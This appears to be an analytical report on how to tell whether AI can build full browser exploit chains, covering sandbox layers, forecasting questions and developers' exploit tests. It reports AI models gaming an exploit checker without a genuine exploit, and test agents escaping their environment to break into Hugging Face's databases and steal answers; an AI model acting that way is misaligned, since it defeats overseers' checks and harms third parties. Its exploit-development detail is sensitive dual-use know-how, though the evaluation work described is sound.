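# Observable signs that would settle whether AI can build full exploit chains

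## What is a full exploit chain, and what would settle whether AI can build one?

A full exploit chain is a set of software flaws that an attacker uses together to break every layer of protection around a target, such as a laptop or a phone. Attackers need chains because software makers no longer assume their code is free of flaws, and they build barriers inside the product to contain a break-in. Getting past all of the barriers has traditionally been slow work for specialists. People who want to know whether AI can now do it have looked at developers' tests, bug-bounty payments, hacking contests, attack statistics and forensic reports. These sources help answer somewhat different questions, and telling those questions apart requires some idea of what a chain consists of.

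### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, and an exploit is code or input that makes use of it. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, which the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser uses to grade its bugs, warns that most crashes do not indicate a vulnerability, since the browser crashes deliberately when, for instance, it runs out of memory. Turning a real vulnerability into an exploit takes a good deal of work, and researchers often stop at a proof of concept, which demonstrates the flaw and its likely impact. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021), which describes an attack the company's security team built against Android phones, stresses that a proof of concept is far from tooling that reliably compromises people.

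A series of exploit primitives fills the gap. These are limited abilities, such as reading a piece of memory, that an attacker combines into a complete exploit. Azad (2020), who surveyed public attacks on the core of the iPhone's operating system for Google's Project Zero, distinguished an exploit "strategy," which extracts the initial primitive from one particular flaw, from an exploit "technique," which turns one primitive into a more useful one and can be reused for other flaws. The later steps can therefore draw on published methods, whether a person or an AI is building the exploit.

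*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) turns this progression into a ladder of 16 abilities that software can check. Its target is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. At the bottom, a model only has to make the engine execute the faulty code. Next, it has to trigger the bug, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the repaired one. The higher steps require primitives that work within the engine's own memory, then primitives that reach the memory of the whole process, and finally control over what the processor executes. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, which is near the bottom of this ladder. Even the top step falls short of a full chain, because the tests run V8 as a standalone program, without the rest of Chrome's defences.

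### The layers between a web page and the computer

Opening a web page means running a stranger's code. Chrome runs it in a renderer, a process with very few rights. *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for Chromium's programmers, lists the levels of privilege. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is close to the top. Below it is the browser process, which can do anything the user can do. The graphics process has slightly fewer rights, and the renderers are at the bottom. Under the guideline, the same piece of code should never combine untrustworthy input, a programming language without memory protection, and high privilege. Web pages are about as untrustworthy as input gets, so Chrome handles them in renderers, where a mistake does the least damage.

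Attackers usually start there too. According to V8's developers, every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began by corrupting memory in a renderer, and in 60% the flaw was in V8 itself.

The attacker then meets a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised program from reaching the rest of the machine. Chrome has two, one inside the other. The inner one surrounds V8's working memory. It replaces ordinary memory addresses with offsets that cannot point outside the sandbox. For objects that lie outside, it uses entry numbers in a table of addresses, which is also stored outside. According to the V8 documentation, the designers assume that an attacker can already change any memory inside the sandbox at will, because typical flaws in the engine allow it. Escaping this sandbox requires an additional vulnerability.

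That gives the attacker control of the renderer process, which is still inside the outer sandbox. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the project's design document for Windows, tells developers to treat the code in such a process as malicious almost from the moment it starts. The renderer's credentials give it access to practically nothing on the machine. When it needs more, it has to send a request to the browser process, which checks the request against a policy. An attacker can look for a flaw in the browser process or in the operating system, since there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling Windows services. *Sandboxing V8*, a slide deck by Google engineer Groß, lists the three things an attacker therefore needs: a V8 vulnerability, an escape from the V8 sandbox and an escape from the Chrome sandbox.

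Real attacks look much like this. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of attacks in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe several chains of three or more vulnerabilities. All the browser sandbox escapes they analysed from that year went through the operating system or the device's hardware components, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

The number of links a chain needs depends on the target and the access the attacker wants. GitHub's Android chain began with a flaw in Chrome's audio code, escaped the sandbox through a flaw in payment processing, and took over the kernel through a Qualcomm graphics driver. It continued to the kernel because an attacker who escapes Chrome's sandbox on Android has only the limited rights of an ordinary app. On a Windows desktop, code that runs outside the browser with the user's full rights already earns Chromium's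 highest severity rating. The target's version also matters, because crucial parts of GitHub's chain only ever existed in the beta release of Chrome, which explains the "one day short" in the title.

One flaw is rarely enough, and Chromium's grading rules reflect this by rating a chain that leads to code execution outside the sandbox as critical and the individual bugs in it lower. The same rules also list single flaws that are critical by themselves, such as memory corruption in the browser process that a web page can reach. Glazunov and Brand (2020), also of Project Zero, built a working Chrome exploit from one bug in the browser's networking code. Chrome's developers had by then moved that code out of the browser process and begun to reduce its privileges. The number of bugs is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker, human or AI, has achieved, and it is better to look at which protective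 layers the exploit crossed.

It also matters whether the flaws were new. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone first uses or shows it. An n-day is already public or patched, but still present on machines that nobody has updated. Published definitions of a zero-day differ slightly. RAND, the American research institute, defines it by the lack of a public fix. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Charrier and colleagues count only flaws that attackers exploited maliciously before a patch was available, so their statistics exclude a chain that a researcher reports privately to Google. For judging AI, the practical difference is that a zero-day chain requires finding the flaws as well as exploiting them. Someone who builds an n-day exploit can read the patch to see where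 the flaw was, which is why Lee and Brumley give their models the patch.

### Four claims inside one question

"Can AI build full exploit chains?" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

The most modest claim is that a model can build a chain in a laboratory. A single case would settle this, provided the target had all its protections switched on and somebody other than the model checked the result. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows why both conditions matter. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser, but it worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, and they said this was not a full chain. They also had to tighten their automatic checker several times, because the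 model kept finding ways to pass without a genuine exploit.

A stronger claim is that a model can build a chain with little human help in choosing targets, correcting errors or joining the parts. The finished exploit is weak evidence for this, since the same code could come from a model working alone or from an expert who corrected it repeatedly. The claim has to be judged from a record of the work, including the instructions, the hints, the dead ends and who noticed them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the work was divided for a chain that the security firm XBOW completed that August. AI agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts, while people picked the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. Joining pieces is a large part of building a chain, so the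 case is much better evidence of what a skilled person can do with a model than of what a model can do alone.

Another claim is that AI can do this repeatedly, against many hardened targets. One success is weak evidence for this unless we also know the number of failures. Opus 4.6 turned a vulnerability into an exploit in two cases, after hundreds of attempts on dozens of bugs, and Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that the flaw they analysed was easier than most. To support a claim about reliability, a test needs a list of targets fixed in advance, a count of the attempts, and preferably the cost. The targets also need to vary, because ten chains against one browser might all depend on the same weak component.

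The last claim is that attackers build chains with AI in practice. Laboratory results can make this plausible but can't establish it, and the evidence from real incidents is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to say with confidence whether a trend comes from AI assistance or from something unrelated. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) opens with a criminal of limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. Extortion of this kind does not require a full exploit chain, so the episode by itself is not evidence that AI built one.

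The four claims don't have to come true in order. A spy agency with good engineers could use a heavily steered model in real operations long before any model works alone. Models might also build chains reliably in laboratories while most criminals ignore them because easier routes remain open. Charrier and colleagues describe one such route, in which common flaws in business software let attackers run code reliably without the complexity of memory-corruption exploits.

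### What makes a sign informative

A signpost is an observation that someone names as evidence for or against a claim, ideally before it occurs. Naming it early helps prevent people from deciding afterwards that whatever happened confirms what they already believed.

The strength of a signpost is its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. People tend to forget the second probability. Suppose a sophisticated phone exploit turns up in the wild. That is very likely if attackers are using AI to build chains, but it is also very likely if they aren't, because people have built chains for years. GitHub's chain came from one researcher, who had published research to build on and no special resources except time. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the discovery should hardly change anyone's mind unless investigators find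 something in the exploit that human authors would be unlikely to leave.

A sign that arrives after the damage can still settle the question, but it can't serve as a warning. Early signs tend to be weaker evidence because they concern steps on the way to a chain, and the remaining steps may prove harder than expected. Ben Asher and colleagues presented their Firefox result in March 2026 as an early warning. XBOW had its Chrome chain by August, using another company's model and a good deal of human direction. In hindsight the warning was a good one, but a reader in March could not have known how long the missing part would take.

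The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose an observer gives one of the four claims a 20% chance of being true. The observer has picked a sign that has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. (The numbers are invented, to show the method.) The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Now imagine 1,000 worlds that match these beliefs. The claim is true in 200 of them, and the sign appears in 120 of those. It is false in the other 800, and the sign appears in 80 of those as well, for some other reason. An observer who sees the sign is in one of 200 worlds, and in 120 of them the claim is true:

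120 / (120 + 80) = 60%

If the sign fails to appear, 80 worlds remain in which the claim is true and 720 in which it is false:

80 / (80 + 720) = 10%

So one observation triples the estimate, and its absence halves it. A second sign of the same strength would take the observer from 60% to 90%, but only if it is independent of the first. Two news articles about the same demonstration count as one sign. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses Bayesian networks, probability diagrams that show which quantities depend on which others, to help avoid errors such as this double counting.

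Concealment changes what an observer can conclude from the absence of a sign. The calculation above applies only if the observer hears about the event behind the sign whenever it happens, and in computer security that is often not the case. Attackers hide their exploits because a discovered flaw soon gets patched, and a company may keep a worrying test result to itself. Suppose that the same share of these events stays secret whether the claim is true or false.

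| Share of events that stays hidden | Chance of seeing the sign if the claim is true | Chance of seeing it if the claim is false | Estimate after seeing it | Estimate after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 10% |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60% | about 16% |
| Nine in ten | 0.06 | 0.01 | 60% | about 19% |

A visible sign is still equally strong evidence, because secrecy reduces the chance of seeing it by the same factor whether or not AI can build full exploit chains. But when nine in ten events are hidden, seeing no sign is almost no evidence, and an observer who has seen none should stay almost exactly at their starting estimate of 20%.

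Google's attack statistics are a real example of this difficulty. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. They take this as a sign that hardening works, but they also judge that attackers have become better at hiding, which could also have reduced the number of browser attacks detected.

Secrecy may also hide genuine cases more often than false alarms, which makes a visible sign weaker evidence. Suppose half of the genuine cases stay hidden while every false alarm gets into the news. The chance of seeing the sign is now 0.3 if the claim is true and still 0.1 if it is false, so the ratio drops from 6 to 3, and seeing the sign raises the estimate from 20% to only 43%. Something like this is plausible for the claim about real attackers, because they have strong reasons to keep quiet, while a vendor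 of security products may gain from attributing an attack to AI.

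## Which signs did forecasters propose, and how would their questions be decided?

Security researchers, government analysts, AI developers and users of forecasting websites have described what they would count as evidence of dangerous AI hacking. Most of the signs they proposed are either broader than a full exploit chain, such as an attack that does great damage, or narrower, such as the discovery of one flaw. The closest to a full chain is a threshold that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set for its own models.

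### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for models that could contribute to "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. (Anthropic and Meta have published policies of a similar kind.) For cybersecurity it has two levels. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

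- Equipped with tools, it can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems in the real world, and it needs no human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise novel strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

OpenAI undertook to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate standards for safeguards and security.

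Neither condition explicitly requires a chain. The first nearly does, because exploits of all severity levels must include the most severe, which in a browser such as Chrome usually means escaping the sandbox. But Chromium also gives its top rating to some single flaws. A model could meet the second condition without any memory-corruption exploit if it found a novel way to break in with stolen passwords. A Critical rating is therefore strong evidence about chains only when the company also describes what the model did.

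The wording is also vague, with no number for "many" and no list of hardened systems. OpenAI later explained that the High level includes models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems. On that reading, a model that builds a full chain against one well-defended product might still be only High.

The rating changed quickly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, kept the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The model could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing it failed to carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra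 had reached that level. The evidence included a chain that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, so in this case the sign did concern full exploit chains.

*Path to Astra* repeats the formal conditions but also paraphrases them more loosely, describing a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". If a researcher corrected the model twice in a week, it would fail the formal condition "without human intervention" but still fit the paraphrase. Two days later, when OpenAI released the model, it used almost the same words as the paraphrase in its *Safety overview* (2026).

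Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's reading of its terms. An internal advisory group oversees the framework, the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee supervises. The company has a reason not to declare the level lightly, since it delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks. But it also has a product to sell, and "first model to reach Critical" could be good publicity. I think the announcement is substantial evidence, but weaker than the same verdict from an outside body.

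### Signs from governments and analysts

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" in the period to 2027, and predicted that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the scale that British government analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely.

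An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to check such a judgement. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven a break-in "end to end". The agents were models that OpenAI was testing on security problems. They broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's databases to steal the answers (Fortune, 2026). The break-in was automated and ran from start to finish, but the NCSC did not define "advanced" and no attacker had ordered it, so readers could disagree about whether it refutes the forecast or was an accident of a different kind.

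The NCSC was much more confident about a second sign. It said AI would almost certainly further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days. These disclosed flaws are called n-days, and an attacker who moves faster may need only one of them.

Other analysts made predictions about real attacks and their consequences. State of AI, an annual report on the field, predicted that an attack driven by deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Its editors did not count a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Anthropic's own model did most of the work, because no such debate followed. After the Hugging Face incident, Epoch AI, a research group, predicted many more real attacks of equal or greater sophistication if AI systems with that level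 of skill became widely available. While access remains restricted, a lack of such attacks is not evidence against the prediction.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, proposed as a sign an AI system that makes people without expertise significantly better at sophisticated cyberattacks, at developing biological or nuclear weapons, or at causing other severe harm. Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* is a prediction market on this question (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Carlini would decide it from the AI companies' own reports, or from independent ones if the companies' reports seemed untrustworthy. A result in biology alone would be enough for a Yes.

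| Who and when | Condition | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical, first condition | Working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, with no human intervention | Little human help; repeated success |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical, second condition | Novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from a general goal alone | Little human help, but possibly without a chain |
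| OpenAI, April 2025: High | Automation of whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or of finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws | Little human help, but possibly without a chain |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks in the period to 2027 (judged unlikely) | Little human help; use by attackers |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Less time between disclosure and exploitation (judged almost certain) | Use by attackers, indirectly |
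| Carlini, on Manifold, before 2026 | A model makes non-experts significantly better at sophisticated cyberattacks or other severe harm | None directly |
| State of AI, 2025 | An attack by agents or deepfakes leads to an emergency NATO or UN debate | Use by attackers, indirectly |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Many more attacks at least as sophisticated as the Hugging Face incident, if such models become widely available | Use by attackers, but possibly without a chain |

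No entry in the table separately tests the most modest claim, that a model can build one exploit chain in a laboratory with whatever help it needs.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

People have to be more precise on forecasting platforms, because every question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding its outcome. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities and the site combines them. Manifold is a play-money market where the price serves as the probability. Neither site appears to have a question about a full exploit chain, whether in a laboratory, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own or in an attack. The closest questions are about damage, unauthorised access or the discovery of single flaws.

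Several Metaculus questions that opened in May 2023 concerned damage. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required that people "widely" attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The same phrase appears in *Will a stock exchange halt trading for >24 hours* (Metaculus, 2023), *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (Metaculus, 2023), and *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* (dschwarz and will_aldred), which covers trade secrets and other intellectual property. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus) required only that an attack use large language models (LLMs) "in some important way". *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal role* (Metaculus, 2025), a question about 2025, drew three forecasters,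 who put the probability at 19%.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected predictions from a crowd, wrote the most detailed criteria. Its *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required substantial use of AI, attribution to a state, and measurable disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an outage of at least two hours, in one of 19 countries.

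Questions about unauthorized access come closer to testing hacking skill. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) covered the period before 2025, and a longer version runs to 2033. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks for the date when an AI does this outside its designated environment. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025* was the most technical of these. It would have resolved Yes only if AI software had installed itself from one computer to the next, across a sequence of three, against the owners' will. It had 108 traders and resolved No.

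Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* covers single flaws and requires an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Manifold's *Stephen Casper*, named after an AI safety researcher, is about whether the public will have access by the end of 2026 to a system whose cyber capabilities match those of Anthropic's model Mythos in April. Its criteria include exploit development, so it is perhaps the closest of these questions to full exploit chains, but its answer is only meaningful to someone who knows what Mythos could do. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires damage of more than $100 million in 2026. A Metaculus question that followed the Hugging Face break-in is about whether it will be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" of agents copied any of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers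 that make up a trained model.

| Condition | Platform | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | Metaculus (dschwarz and will_aldred) | 84 | 0.5%, before 2025 | No |
| Theft of intellectual property over $10 million, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | Metaculus (dschwarz and will_aldred) | 63 | 5%, October 2024 | No, on Manifold's copy |
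| Stock exchange closed for over 24 hours, widely attributed to AI | Metaculus | 73 | 0.3%, before 2025 | No |
| Major attack on voting systems, widely attributed to an AI | Metaculus | 75 | 0.1%, before 2025 | No |
| Major attack that uses LLMs in some important way | Metaculus | 32 | 35%, before October 2024 | No |
| AI reported to have independently gained unauthorised access before 2025 | Metaculus | 29 | 5%, December 2024 | No |
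| Date on which an AI gains access outside its environment | Metaculus | 14 | July 2028 (median), July 2025 | End of 2049 |
| AI-enabled state attack disrupts critical infrastructure | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 67 | 4%, July 2026 | No |
| AI agent discovers a new flaw that receives a CVE number | Manifold | 17 | 90%, April 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Public system matches Mythos | Manifold | – | 90%, June 2026 | End of 2026 |
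| Loss of control costs over $100 million | Manifold | 26 | 25%, May 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Confirmed theft of OpenAI weights in the Hugging Face incident | Metaculus | 14 | 7%, September 2026 | End of 2026 |

The column of Noes is hardly evidence about whether attackers are building chains with AI. Suppose the chance of a Yes on the state attack on infrastructure was 5% if they were and 3% if they weren't (again, invented numbers). The likelihood ratio of a No is then 0.95 / 0.97, or about 0.98. An observer who started out thinking it 20% likely that attackers were building chains with AI would end at 19.7%.

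### How the criteria would misjudge real events

The phrase "widely attributed" makes the answer depend on what people say about an attack. Suppose a spy agency uses an AI-built chain to read a few diplomats' phones. The victims may never notice, and an investigator who finds the exploit may be unable to tell what wrote it, so the question resolves No. If criminals instead enter a power company's network with a password given away in reply to an AI-written email, the question resolves Yes as long as the losses are large enough and newspapers call it an AI cyberattack, even though nobody built an exploit. Manifold's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, which copies the Metaculus question, lists earlier thefts as background but doesn't define the phrase.

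RAND's forecasters had a definition, but it wouldn't settle whether AI can build full exploit chains. It accepts credible reporting that calls an attack "AI-assisted," and it counts AI-written phishing as substantial use. It also excludes attacks by criminals without ties to a state, and espionage that disrupts nothing. Such espionage is one of the most obvious uses for a full exploit chain, so the likeliest real case could never produce a Yes.

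Damage thresholds have a similar defect, because damage depends on what the attackers wanted and how well the victim coped, as well as on what the AI could do. Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* required a death, $10 million of damage, or a medical facility, government facility or large company that could not carry on its basic functions. One user asked whether mass phishing with LLM-written emails would count, and the criteria give no clear answer. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that a $100 billion attack would be a poor trigger for expensive countermeasures, because an AI that let less skilled people carry one out would probably pose worse risks elsewhere. The study suggests that $10 billion might be a more useful threshold, but damage on that scale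 would still be weak evidence that the attackers needed an exploit chain.

Several questions exclude AI that people merely use as a tool, since otherwise any hacker with a chatbot would qualify. But the exclusions confuse who had the idea with who did the work. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs to 2045 and stood at 61% with three traders, rules out cases in which a person told the AI to break in. An AI that was told "get into this phone" and built the whole chain alone would not count. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* allows the same instruction if the person leaves the planning to the AI. Its creator promised to annul the question for cases "somewhere in between", which would include XBOW's Chrome chain, where people chose the targets and agents wrote the drafts. Traders would find the same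 question's clause on AI-led attacks on widely used services even harder to apply. It states that the attack "shouldn't be possible without the AI involvement", but skilled people have built full chains for years, so on a strict reading almost no AI-built chain could qualify.

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of these clauses because nobody had ordered the AI to attack the company. The incident would very probably satisfy a question about an AI that gains access "independently". It might not satisfy the 2045 market, because that market requires a deployed system rather than a laboratory demonstration, a target whose misuse could cause serious harm, and an official body that treats the breach as serious. A Yes on either question would not settle whether AI can build full exploit chains, because neither depends on which layers of protection the AI crossed.

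Relying on press reports to decide a question adds another source of error. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on prediction markets, describes problems at Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet real money. At Kalshi, a staff member judges whether an event meets the criteria, while Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency vote, often on the basis of a "consensus of credible reporting". Kalshi once settled a question about the size of the Oscars audience using the first figures in the *New York Times*, although the newspaper published corrected ones the next day. A question about AI-built exploits could go wrong in the same way if early reports credited an AI with a chain and a technical account a week later showed that an engineer had joined the parts. On Polymarket, voters changed sides several times over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, partly because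 the media changed their vocabulary. "Autonomous" is a vaguer word than "suit", so a question that depends on it could lead to similar disputes.

Press coverage also depends on disclosure, and Fortune points out that the public knows about the Hugging Face incident only because both companies chose to reveal it. Incident databases, on which the $100 million question relies, depend on the same disclosures and can add errors. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, contains an AI-generated explanation that classes the event as disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had described access to some internal datasets and credentials, and had found no tampering with its public models. Anyone who resolved a question using the OECD entry's label would be relying on an AI-generated overstatement of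 the break-in.

Manifold usually lets the person who wrote a question decide its outcome, which can work well when that person is careful. The creator of a market about which of OpenAI's High thresholds a model would cross first planned to ask Anthropic, if necessary, what a borrowed term meant. The market about CVE numbers is less reassuring. Its creator bought Yes shares at 49%, and in February 2026 said a blog post or paper would count as proof of the AI's role even if a human files the official report. The clarification is reasonable, but it made a Yes easier to reach, and someone with even play money on the outcome should not be the one to make it. The creator also remarked that the question was more about attribution norms than capability. An AI wrote the description of the Mythos market, which calls Mythos a "project or system" and falls back on the "preponderance of evidence" if experts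 disagree.

Strict wording can still draw objections. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025* required that an incident be directly attributed to an AI system or its misuse. One trader objected that this standard could not be met, and another wanted a separate question on cyberattacks.

Closing dates also cause problems. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* has 2033 in its title, but a user noticed that the market was set to close in 2030. It stood at 88% in April 2025. The Metaculus version for the period before 2025 stood at 5%, but it had opened with about three weeks left, so the gap is mostly due to the difference in time allowed. On the question that asks for a date, forecasters in July 2025 gave only a 25% chance that the event would happen before 30 January 2027. The Hugging Face incident, if it counts, came six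 months before that date.

A deadline can also fall between an attack and its discovery. RAND's question closed and resolved on the same day, 1 July 2026, so an attack in June that investigators traced to AI in August would not have counted.

### A question about chains

A better question would test one claim, specify a technical result, and leave the decision to people who can examine the evidence. The draft below tests the claim that AI can build an exploit chain with little human help.

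**Will an AI system build a full exploit chain without human steering in a test that starts in 2027?** The question resolves Yes if an outside body with no financial tie to the AI's developer or operator confirms by 30 June 2028 that one attempt met all of the following conditions. Before the attempt, the body must register the target, a widely used desktop browser and operating system, both in their newest stable versions with all default protections on. When the browser opens a web page, the exploit must run code outside every browser sandbox, with at least the full rights of the logged-in user. No vulnerability in the chain may have a fix or public description when the attempt starts. People may supply the target, general-purpose tools and one written instruction. After the start they may restart failed equipment, but they may not give hints, correct errors, choose flaws or join parts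 of the chain. The body must reproduce the result on its own machine and examine the complete record of the work. Three judges, named before the question opens and barred from betting on it, decide by majority from the body's report, and press reports do not count. If nobody completes a qualifying test, the judges annul the question. If tests take place and none succeeds, it resolves No.

Registering the target in advance settles what counts as "hardened". It would have excluded both Claude Opus 4.6's Firefox exploit and GitHub's Android chain, since neither targeted a stable release with all its defences on. The draft covers only desktops because escaping the browser's sandbox can achieve much less on a phone.

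The second condition depends on which layers an attack crosses rather than how much damage it does. It does not require a particular number of flaws, so a single bug that got through every layer would count. Purists may object that one bug is not a chain. They could require at least two, but that would exclude what might be the more impressive attack.

The rule on new flaws refers to the start of the attempt because two parties can find the same vulnerability independently. Without that date, a routine patch halfway through the test would turn a success into a failure. The rule can't exclude a flaw that the developer knew about privately and that somehow reached the model, but an examiner with the complete record might notice it.

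The condition on steering allows people to give the order, which several existing questions forbid. It does not allow them to help with the technical work, including by supplying a tool that somebody wrote for one particular flaw. They may restart a crashed computer but may not restart the model with a better hint, and the record has to show which kind of restart took place.

The question could borrow its standard of proof from hacking contests. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, requires contestants to demonstrate their entries on site, and each entry must be a separate and unique exploit chain. That is a good standard for the exploit itself, and the draft also requires a record of who did what. The six months after the end of 2027 leave time for the proof to be examined and for software makers to fix the flaws before the details become public.

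The annulment rule exists because of secrecy. If no developer agrees to a test, the public learns nothing about the model, and resolving the question as No would wrongly suggest otherwise. But forecasters are then estimating the chance of success given that a qualifying test takes place. Developers are more likely to volunteer when private trials have gone well, so a forecast of 70% would not mean a 70% chance that a typical leading model could do it. *Mantic Monday* describes the same problem with conditional markets in elections, where the condition itself carries information about the outcome. If several developers committed in advance to take part, whatever their private results, that would remove much of the bias.

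The draft could be adapted to test the claim about repeated success. The outside body would register ten varied targets instead of one, with a fixed budget for each, and forecasters would predict how many the AI breaks.

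## What do AI developers' own tests show?

AI developers are well placed to run these tests because they have their models months before the public does, can switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse, and can pay for hundreds of attempts. In March 2026, the best browser exploit Anthropic had shown worked only because its researchers had removed Firefox's sandbox. By the end of October, the company had described a chain of four new flaws that broke out of an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac. That comes close to settling the claim that a model can build a chain in a laboratory. It is less clear how much people helped and how often the models fail.

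### Firefox without its sandbox

The March result followed a search for bugs in Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe how Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The researchers then tested whether the model could also exploit them.

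The researchers gave the model the flaws, a virtual machine and an automatic checker. An exploit passed if it read a secret file on the checker's machine and wrote a copy elsewhere, because a script in Firefox's JavaScript engine should not be able to do either. The researchers ran the engine as a separate program, stripped down to resemble a browser process without a sandbox. They made about 350 attempts, which cost roughly $4,000, and varied the hints about which code to examine. Two attempts (about 0.6%) succeeded. Five other Anthropic models failed every time.

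A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected companies and open-source developers (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model produced a working exploit 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts. Martin Alderson's blog post *Has Mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe* (2026) gives a success rate of 72.4%, taken from Anthropic's chart, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6. The two Mythos Preview figures would be consistent if there were 250 attempts (181 / 250 = 72.4%).

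This was an enormous improvement, but only on the first link of an exploit chain, because the test still had no sandbox. Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts against Firefox did not each use a different flaw.

### A chain that outsiders could not check

Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview built full chains. One browser exploit joined four vulnerabilities to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. They describe another as a web page that lets an attacker write directly to the kernel of any visitor's machine. If these accounts are accurate, the model had built a full chain by early April, one month after Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude was not yet doing so.

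It is hard to tell how much of this Mythos Preview did alone. For several browsers, it found the first primitives and joined them without help. The researchers then "worked with" the model to make the exploits more serious. The exploit that reached the kernel gained its sandbox escape at this stage. Elsewhere, though, Carlini and colleagues list a browser sandbox escape among the exploits that the model wrote autonomously. They may mean a different exploit, but they withheld the details of them all because the flaws had no fixes yet.

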